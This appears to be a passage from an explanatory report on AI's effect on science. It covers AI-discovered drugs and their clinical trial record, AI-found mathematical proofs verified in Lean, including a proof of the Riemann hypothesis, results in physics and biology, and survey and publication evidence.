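A compound that changes tumour cells in a laboratory dish, as CellGemma's did, is still at an early stage of drug development. Machine learning has sped up some early steps, and companies are now testing dozens of drugs that it helped to find. None of these drugs had full approval in the United States by November 2026. So far, they seem to fail in the middle stage of human trials about as often as other drugs.

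### From target to approval

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists look for a ligand, a molecule that binds to the target. They then alter it until it also dissolves, reaches the right tissue, stays in the body long enough and does no serious harm. If the resulting molecule does well in cells and animals, a company can test it in people.

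AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises the phases of human testing as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes them. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000. The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

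Daphne Koller, who founded the drug company insitro, divides this work into three tasks: finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and showing that the drug helps patients. She thinks most of AI's visible progress has been on the second task (Shaywitz, *AI in Drug R&D*, 2026). A good ligand, a molecule that binds well to its target, is still far from a finished drug. Public databases list more than a million ligands with some biological effect, but only thousands of drugs have ever reached the market.

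### What faster design can change

According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25% to 30% from phase 3. At those rates, if 100 candidates enter phase 1, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3 and 6 pass it. About 47 fail in phase 2, as many as in the other two phases combined. Other estimates of the phase 3 rate are higher, which would mean more drugs pass, but phase 2 would still have the most failures.

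| Change | Candidates that pass phase 3, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| Chemists design each molecule in a third of the time | 6.4, but sooner |
| Phase 1 success rises from 70% to 90% | 8.2 |
| Phase 2 success rises from 33% to 50% | 9.6 |

Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI throughout its early research, says it takes 13 months on average to find a drug candidate after starting a project, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. This saves roughly one and a half to three years of a development process that can take as many as 15. A company could use the time to design more molecules, but doubling the number of candidates will double the number of drugs only if somebody also pays for twice as many trials. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* concedes that none of these advances matter unless the drugs prove safe and effective in trials.

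*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a paper led by the chemist Andreas Bender and co-written by Shaywitz, makes a similar calculation. It compares equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at each stage, and finds that raising clinical success rates, especially around phase 2, would help most. Much AI work concerns earlier stages, where researchers have plenty of labelled data.

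### Predicting how a drug sits in a protein

AlphaFold 2 leaves out any drug attached to a protein, but its successor, AlphaFold 3, also accepts small molecules. It places all the atoms by diffusion, the technique GenCast uses for weather. Chemists call the predicted position of the drug molecule its pose, and usually count a pose as correct if its atoms are on average within about 2 Å of their measured positions.

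A program can meet that standard with a molecule that could not exist, such as one with overlapping atoms. PoseBusters, a widely used test, therefore also checks whether the bond lengths and angles make sense and whether the drug collides with the protein. It uses recently measured structures, but a new structure may closely resemble an old one, so a program can do well by imitating examples from its training data. Later tests group their cases by similarity to the training data to show when this happens.

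Unfamiliar cases are still hard. IsoDDE is a newer system from Isomorphic Labs, the company that DeepMind's parent set up to find drugs with AlphaFold's methods. Dubach (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* that it doubles AlphaFold 3's performance on hard benchmarks. If those benchmarks measure the share of poses predicted correctly, AlphaFold 3 got at least half of them wrong. Dubach also writes that IsoDDE can model proteins that change shape around a drug and find hidden pockets, including one that took experimenters 15 years to discover.

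Dubach considers it plausible but unproven that such predictions will increase success in phase 2. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not named a drug candidate by the end of July, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey. Isomorphic's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had moved the target for its first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

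### Rentosertib

Insilico's drug rentosertib is a better test of AI's contribution, because software helped choose the target as well as design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Half of untreated patients die within two to three years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found the drug.

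A program called PandaOmics combined measurements of patients' lung tissue with maps of protein interactions and text from papers, grant applications and trial records. The team searched only for fairly new targets that a small molecule could reach, and only among kinases, which are proteins that switch other proteins on or off. PandaOmics ranked a kinase called TNIK first. Researchers had already linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating this disease.

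The team had tested the method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies later pursued. This shows that the method can predict which targets will interest the industry. It is weaker evidence that the targets are right, since most drugs aimed at promising targets fail.

A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Other researchers had already published the structure of TNIK with two earlier inhibitors attached, which gave the program a good starting point. The chemists specified which part of the pocket a molecule should bond with and which deeper cavity it should fill. They made the most promising molecules and soon found some that bound strongly. But these molecules barely dissolved, broke down quickly in liver extracts, and interfered with enzymes that process other drugs. Another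 round of design fixed enough of these problems to produce rentosertib. It took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing the candidate. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers raised no serious safety concerns.

The next trial, an early phase 2 study (phase 2a), included 71 patients at 21 sites in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes its design. Doctors randomly assigned patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and patients could stay on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (mL) in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, Drug Discovery and Development reported. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common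 reasons for stopping treatment.

A difference of 119 mL would matter to patients, but each group had only about 18 people, and the disease progresses very differently from one person to another. Suppose the change in lung capacity varies between patients with a standard deviation of 200 mL. The uncertainty in the difference between two groups is then:

standard error = 200 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 67 mL

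If the drug had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 119 mL in either direction about 7% of the time, and more often for whichever of three doses had the most extreme result. This is therefore encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the drug works. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that lasts for years.

Companies often follow such a result with a larger phase 2b trial to settle the dose. Insilico skipped this step in China and went directly to phase 3, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The company announced the phase 3 trial's first patient on 9 September 2026. The trial is to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, who will take rentosertib or a placebo every day for a year. The main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, according to GeneOnline. If the two groups are equal in size,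 the standard error falls to about 22 mL on the same assumption, which should be small enough to show whether an effect like the earlier one is real.

Insilico Medicine (2026) calls this the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Generate:Biomedicines had started a phase 3 trial of an asthma antibody engineered with AI nine months earlier, so the claim depends on what counts as "driven by generative AI".

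### Success rates so far

According to the most cited count, from 2024, 75 molecules discovered with AI had entered trials since 2015. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 of them had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023, 21 successfully. In a newer analysis, the IQVIA Institute, a research group within a health data company, compared small companies' AI-enabled programmes with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*).

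| | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered molecules, 2024 count | 88% | about 40% |
| AI-enabled programmes at small companies, IQVIA | 75% | about the same as similar companies |
| Drugs in general, various estimates | 40–70% | 29–40% |

As the range in the last row shows, how good the results look depends heavily on the baseline. A rate of 88% is excellent compared with the usual historical figure of 40% to 65%, but less impressive compared with the FDA's 70%. The samples are also small. With 21 successes out of 24, the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 97%. The phase 2 figure is much less certain. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, PitchBook, a firm that tracks investment, noted that AI-focused companies had completed just ten trials, evidently meaning phase 2 trials. Four successes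 out of ten are compatible with any true rate from about 12% to 74%.

A count presented at the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2026 meeting is larger but uses a looser definition. According to IntuitionLabs, it included 117 AI-enabled candidates from 63 companies; 60 of the candidates had completed phase 1, and only eight had completed phase 2.

A likely explanation for the gap between the phases is that AI is producing better molecules without choosing better targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, whereas phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. PitchBook suggests that the phase 1 results could reflect better target selection, but testing a drug in healthy volunteers can't show whether it treats a disease.

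According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues doubt even the advantage in phase 1, because most AI-derived programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. IQVIA's comparison with similar companies only partly addresses this, because companies of the same size may choose targets of very different difficulty.

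### Failures

DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder from the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner, entered trials in January 2020. News reports called it a world first. The exploratory research had taken less than a year, instead of the usual four and a half. The partners dropped the drug after phase 1, although *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes its safety profile as favourable.

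Other candidates reached patients but did not help them enough. BenevolentAI tested its eczema treatment in a 28-day trial of 91 adults. The drug was safe, but it missed the trial's goals for both itch and inflammation. Verge Genomics used AI to find a target for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease. In an early trial of its drug, a blood marker of nerve damage rose, although the company had expected it to fall.

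REC-994, Recursion's drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, is the case most relevant to rentosertib. In phase 2, half of the patients on the high dose had smaller lesions, compared with 28% on placebo. But Recursion ended the programme in May 2025, and *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the setback to limited efficacy.

None of this is unusual in the drug industry, where most candidates fail. It does show that AI-derived drugs fail for familiar reasons.

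### How much the early results count for

Optimists can make a good case even though no drug found with AI has been approved. If more candidates pass phase 1 and the same share of those pass phase 2, more will reach phase 3. Roland adds that if AI were only getting more weak drugs through phase 1, the phase 2 success rate should have fallen, and it has not. The lack of approvals is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because DSP-1181 entered trials less than seven years ago and development often takes longer.

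Sceptics reply that patients and drug companies have yet to see the benefit. Bender and colleagues call the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". IQVIA found that success rates across the industry were unchanged in 2025, while total development times rose to match the longest of the past decade. Shaywitz observes that genomics and other important advances did not obviously make drug research more productive either. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), expects AI to help with paperwork and statistics but not with the expensive job of running trials at hundreds of sites.

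Koller makes a more basic criticism, comparing better molecule design to making keys for the wrong locks. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved only 37 targets. Insitro has a commercial interest in this argument, but the phase 2 record fits it. Finding better targets will require more measurements of human disease, and virtual cells may eventually help to choose them. Even then, a trial must last long enough for patients to improve or decline, and faster computers do not shorten that time.

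The Phase 2 success rate is probably the best early sign to watch, but it will take a while to gather enough results. Researchers would need about 140 trials to distinguish a true rate of 40% from PitchBook's industry average of 29% by the usual statistical standards.

### Against the five tests

Drug development as a whole lacks the shared data and tests that pose prediction and protein structure prediction have. A double-blind randomised trial is a stricter test than any benchmark, but it evaluates one drug at a time and takes years. AI has come closest to a clear success in phase 1 trials, but the groups compared there may differ in more than their use of AI.

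Primack and Rychlewski report that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. Large drug companies also keep signing deals for AI-based discovery. Methods for predicting protein shapes have carried over to predicting where drug molecules bind to proteins, but not to predicting which drugs will help patients.

Whether drugs found with AI are reaching use depends partly on which drugs count. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, beat an approved rival in a phase 3 trial in June 2026, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. Some trackers would count it as the first approval of a drug found with AI. But IntuitionLabs traces the molecule mainly to physics-based calculations that began around 2016, aimed at a target other researchers had already validated. Its approval would therefore be little evidence on whether machine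 learning can choose better targets, whereas a good phase 3 result for rentosertib would be direct evidence that it had done so at least once.

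## Mathematics and discoveries by general-purpose models

Computers can check even a very long mathematical proof in about a day, whereas finding out whether rentosertib works will take a year of treatment for each patient. During 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics much faster than people ever had. This change came from general language models, which also write code and answer everyday questions, after companies had trained them to reason. In protein structure, the change started with the field's own dataset and a specialist network. When a general model solved an 80-year-old geometry problem in May, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that nobody had tuned it for mathematics or helped it with the solution.

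### Training on checkable answers

A language model trained to predict words in textbooks and research papers learns what mathematical writing looks like, but a plausible next sentence can still be wrong. Companies therefore add a training stage called reinforcement learning. Developers give the model a problem with a known answer, and the model writes out a long chain of reasoning and an answer. A program awards one point if the model's answer matches the known one and none otherwise. Training makes the words in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

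Companies publish few details about their newest models, but in a common version of this method the model tries each problem several times:

adjustment = points for this attempt − average points for all attempts at the problem

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so the adjustment is +0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all eight fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can solve some of the time and that a program can mark. Mathematics and programming have plenty of these, which is probably one reason models improved so quickly at both. Developers don't have to show the model how to reason. Habits that earn points, such as trying small cases or dropping a failing approach, are also useful on many other problems.

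Marking only the final answer can give credit to faulty reasoning, which sometimes leads to the right number. It also doesn't work for the many research problems that require a proof, because a proof has no final answer to compare. Developers can avoid both problems by having a computer check every step. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes steps and a program called Lean checks them. The system solved nine of the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

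### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it is the most popular such language among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

Lean's website gives a short example, a proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. If the number n is prime, it is its own prime factor. If not, some smaller number k, greater than 1, divides it. The proof then applies the theorem to k, which gives a prime that divides k and therefore also divides n. For 84, k might be 12, and the prime might be 3. The proof can use its own theorem without being circular because k is smaller than n, so the process must end. Lean rejects the proof unless it includes evidence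 of this.

Lean breaks a proof down into elementary steps, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. A reader still has to make sure that the code states the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean leaves out the word "positive". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the resulting statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no proof of it would pass. A mistake that weakens the statement could instead turn a hard theorem into an easy one with a valid proof.

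The kernel can also have bugs, and AI agents are good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator de Moura (2026), explains that Lean gained four additional kernels after two rounds of such bugs in August 2026. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it can't accept a contradiction unless standard set theory contains one. The official kernel checked that proof, which is a little circular, but a false proof would now have to get past several programs that different people wrote in different languages.

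### From contest problems to open ones

Models improved quickly on FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI's set of hard math problems with known answers. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the level saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

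Open problems are a harder test because their answers can't already be in the training data. For some of them, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. One problem on Epoch AI's separate list of open problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can check a proposed grid in a moment by comparing about 223,000 pairs of rows.

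In 2025 the gains on such problems were modest. A team using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve tried 67 problems and slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), one of the mathematicians thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture by Erdős. In 1946 he had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 10,000 points with unit spacing has 19,800 such pairs, nearly two per point. Better-chosen grids have slightly more, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has many more than those. The model found arrangements that do, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The Decoder reports that a week later human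 researchers adapted the proof's main technique to disprove another major conjecture. In July an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem dating from 1939, and mathematicians had confirmed the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the computation for all ten would have cost a customer about $2,000. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems, roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so it had given the model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Most of the results are general proofs,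 and only 78 are counterexamples. An average result took about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber gets, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code, though about 45% of the full set did. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed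 that the code always covered the main result, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the most systematic count, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. During 2026, people and AI systems resolved 95 of the top 300. AI systems or people working with them resolved 88 of these, and people alone resolved seven (quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph, *Mathematical Proofs by AI*, 2026). Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, although some mathematicians had suspected that AI is mainly good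 at finding them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these problems concerns the prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln t for every whole number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of 78,627 primes, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far off such estimates can be.

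The limit comes from the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The same function can be written as a product with one factor for each prime, so it contains information about all of them. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and studied the points where it equals zero. Apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the wave's height grows roughly as x to the power of the zero's real part. The hypothesis is that all of these real parts equal ½, which would keep the waves as small as possible. For primes up to a million, the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 550, and the actual error is 129.

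In August, an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros proven to have real part ½ from 41.6% to 67.2%, as described in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reasonably replied that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved, since even 99% of the zeros would not be enough. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, the first result to exclude zeros from a strip of fixed width. It limits the error in the estimated number of primes up to 10²⁴ to very roughly 10²¹, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 2 × 10¹².

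Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. It also covers a more general version for a family of related functions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes many rounds of work by Alpöge and Claude, in which Alpöge's expertise played a major part. They started in a simpler setting, and Alpöge then directed the work towards one where they might be able to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Claude's attempts to write the proof for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code.

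Mathematicians normally spend months or years checking a proof of this importance. This time volunteers took about a day, and set out their checks in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

| Question | What the volunteers did |
|---|---|
| Is the hypothesis stated correctly? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in number theory had vetted |
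| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the two and found an exact match |
| Does every step follow? | Lean's official kernel, con-leche and several outside checkers accepted the exported proof |

Nobody had to understand the argument to do any of this. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use them without that assumption, but they still have to work out why the hypothesis is true. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist in France, wrote that the proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years", and Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively.

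### Physics and biology

Some of this ability carries over to theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, for less than $3 each on average. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of its answers wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions.

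Since the problems were unpublished, the model could not have remembered the answers. But well-defined calculations are the part of physics that most resembles mathematics. In September Anthropic reported that Claude had completed an extremely long calculation in quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics. In a post collected on Planet Musings, a physicist calls it a significant accomplishment that surprised the experts, but "in a sense" a mathematics problem, with no fundamental new insight into physics. Neither result involved choosing which theory to test or finding out whether it describes nature.

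Fewer results in biology can be checked quickly. Biologists adapted CRISPR gene editing from a system that bacteria use to cut up the DNA of invading viruses. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. A search like this can show that certain genes often occur together and resemble known ones. Finding out what they do takes laboratory experiments, and in early October the system's function was still unknown.

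Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

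If that is accurate, it rules out the most obvious ways the Copenhagen work could have reached the agents. It does not address Mestre's own explanation, because people who have never seen a rival's data can still heavily guide a search. The two groups may also have found the same system independently, which would not be surprising if they searched similar databases. A full record of the agents' instructions would be the best evidence of how much guidance they had.

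### Who made the discovery?

In mathematics, the human contribution has varied a great deal. OpenAI used a simple prompt for almost all of its October results, so its staff added little to individual proofs. Alpöge added a great deal to the Riemann proof, but apparently could not have found it without Claude. One way to judge the human contribution is to ask whether another competent user would have obtained the same result from the same model. For most of the October results, another user probably would have, but outsiders can't easily test this because the model is unreleased and, as Leech and colleagues note, OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

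People also contribute before a model is prompted. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, spent years curating an online list of Erdős's problems and working out the most sensible version of the ambiguous ones. The models also learned their techniques from human papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick of his, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He calls the solutions "deeply creative". Human mathematicians build on one another's tricks too, so borrowing alone does not disqualify a model as a discoverer, but the original authors deserve a citation.

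Disputes over priority are harder to settle when a company's model and methods are secret. In September OpenAI's model solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down even when the force pushing the fluid is smooth. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the version with no outside force.

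The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the institute's president told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI and that it has not decided who would receive the money. András Juhász of the University of Oxford thinks the purpose of research should come before such questions. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), Juhász argues that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries, and that mathematicians should not leave problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

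### How the five tests apply

Mathematics has had no equivalent of ImageNet or CASP. FrontierMath measured the models' progress, but mathematicians had never used it to compare their own methods, and a model had nearly solved its hardest level about 14 months after that level's launch. The closest thing to a shared test is the stock of open problems. Left to Solve, a public website, lists 57,410 of them, 1,939 already stated in Lean, and counts a solution only if a proof checker accepts it. Open problems are a strictly blind test, since not even an organiser knows the answers. But they are a poor way to rank methods, because each can be solved for the first time only once, and companies choose which attempts to publish.

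A clear win is also harder to define without a contest. AlexNet and its rivals classified the same pictures, but no group of mathematicians worked through OpenAI's 4,000 problems under the same conditions as the models. However, 32 major problems in six months exceeds the historical rate of human progress by a larger margin than AlexNet's over its rivals. The models still fail at most of the problems they attempt, and Quanta Magazine cited the long-running search in number theory for elliptic curves of high rank as an example of AI's current limits.

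Adoption has begun but is hard to measure. Taylor now checks research papers in Lean with AI's help, and has published instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who introduced Taylor's article, would not have believed this in 2024. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but fear that a rush to translate the whole subject into Lean could do lasting damage. Most mathematicians cannot use the strongest models because their developers have not released them.

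Some mathematicians also doubt that a large number of AI solutions helps them. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University as saying that a senior colleague found OpenAI's paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that a journal editor would have rejected it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that good open problems could become scarce. Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but few would teach mathematicians anything.

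General models transfer between tasks better than AlexNet did. AlexNet's successors moved from one image task to another, usually after more training. GPT-6 Astra did well in both number theory and quantum physics without a separate version for each, but this does not show whether such models will replace specialist ones.

Other mathematicians already depend on some of the results. They quickly reused the unit distance technique, for example. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results. One of those results is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout engineering, but the gain is far too small to matter in practice. Aaronson expects practical uses to come once people understand the ideas, as they often have in mathematics. Cryptography may be the first field to feel the effects,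 because its security rests on problems that nobody can solve quickly. By early December, Anthropic had announced that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

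## Evidence about science as a whole

Mathematicians can count solved problems within weeks, but nobody has a comparable count of discoveries across all of science. Surveys and publication records show that many scientists now use AI and that those who do tend to publish more, but it is still unclear whether science as a whole is making discoveries faster. Flawed tests have exaggerated some reported gains, and MIT has disowned a widely cited study that seemed to offer direct proof.

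### What scientists report

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech released *AI in Science*, an unusually broad study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues. It combined three sources. The first was a sample of about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Software removed those unrelated to work, kept those typical of occupations in which research is common, and picked out the scientific ones. The second was an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, for tasks such as predicting protein structures or the weather, with records of how often papers cite them. The third was a survey of more than 600 scientists.

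Nearly half of the scientists surveyed use AI every day. They use specialised models about as much as coding assistants. General models mostly help with analysis, code and manuscripts, while specialised ones make predictions, classify data or generate new data. Much of the daily use therefore speeds up ordinary office work without replacing a field's methods the way AlexNet did in computer vision.

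On average, the scientists reported saving just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. The time saved is about 15% of a 45-hour week, but the number of finished results may rise by much less. Suppose a project needs 10 weeks of analysis and writing and 30 weeks of laboratory work. If AI halves the time for analysis and writing, the project takes 35 weeks instead of 40. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 30 weeks.

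The scientists' other answers suggest that many are running into this limit. They reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI output, and a shift towards safer questions. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls the problem a "validation bottleneck". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that scientists are unlikely to pay for an expensive test unless they have good reason to expect a result. The backlog could mean that AI produces good ideas faster than laboratories can test them, or that it produces many poor ones.

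Google sells Gemini, and 15 of the study's 18 authors work for Google or Google DeepMind. The study does include findings that are awkward for the company, such as the shift towards safer questions. One author, the Google executive James Manyika, also concedes in *Introductory Notes* (Manyika, 2026) that announcements about AI in science have included "hyperbole, overstatement, false claims" and outright failures.

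The larger problem is that people report how much time a tool saves less accurately than how often they use it, because they have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. Enthusiasts may also be more willing to answer a survey about AI. The Gemini records avoid both problems, but they cover only one company's products and cannot show whether an answer led to a correct result. An experiment that gave AI tools to some laboratories at random, then counted confirmed results in all of them, would be much stronger evidence.

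### What the publication record shows

The number of AI-related papers in the natural sciences rose by 26% in 2025 to about 80,150, according to Stanford HAI. They made up 6.8% of all natural science papers, up from less than 1% in 2010. This share is far below the proportion of scientists who use AI daily, probably because few scientists mention routine uses, such as fixing code with a chatbot, in their abstracts.

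The largest study of how AI affects scientists' careers first appeared in 2024, and *Nature* published it in 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where most new AI methods appear, because they wanted to study scientists who use AI rather than those who invent it.

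To find the AI papers, they trained a language model, BERT, to classify papers by title and abstract. It first learned to tell 26,165 papers in eight AI journals and conferences apart from a random sample of other papers. The team then used the model to find more journals and conferences that mostly publish AI work, and trained it again on papers from those. Twelve experts checked the method on 1,320 papers, with three experts judging each one. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of real AI papers it finds with the share of its picks that are AI papers, was 0.875 out of 1. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

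Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for others. Teams on AI papers were smaller, averaging two junior members instead of three.

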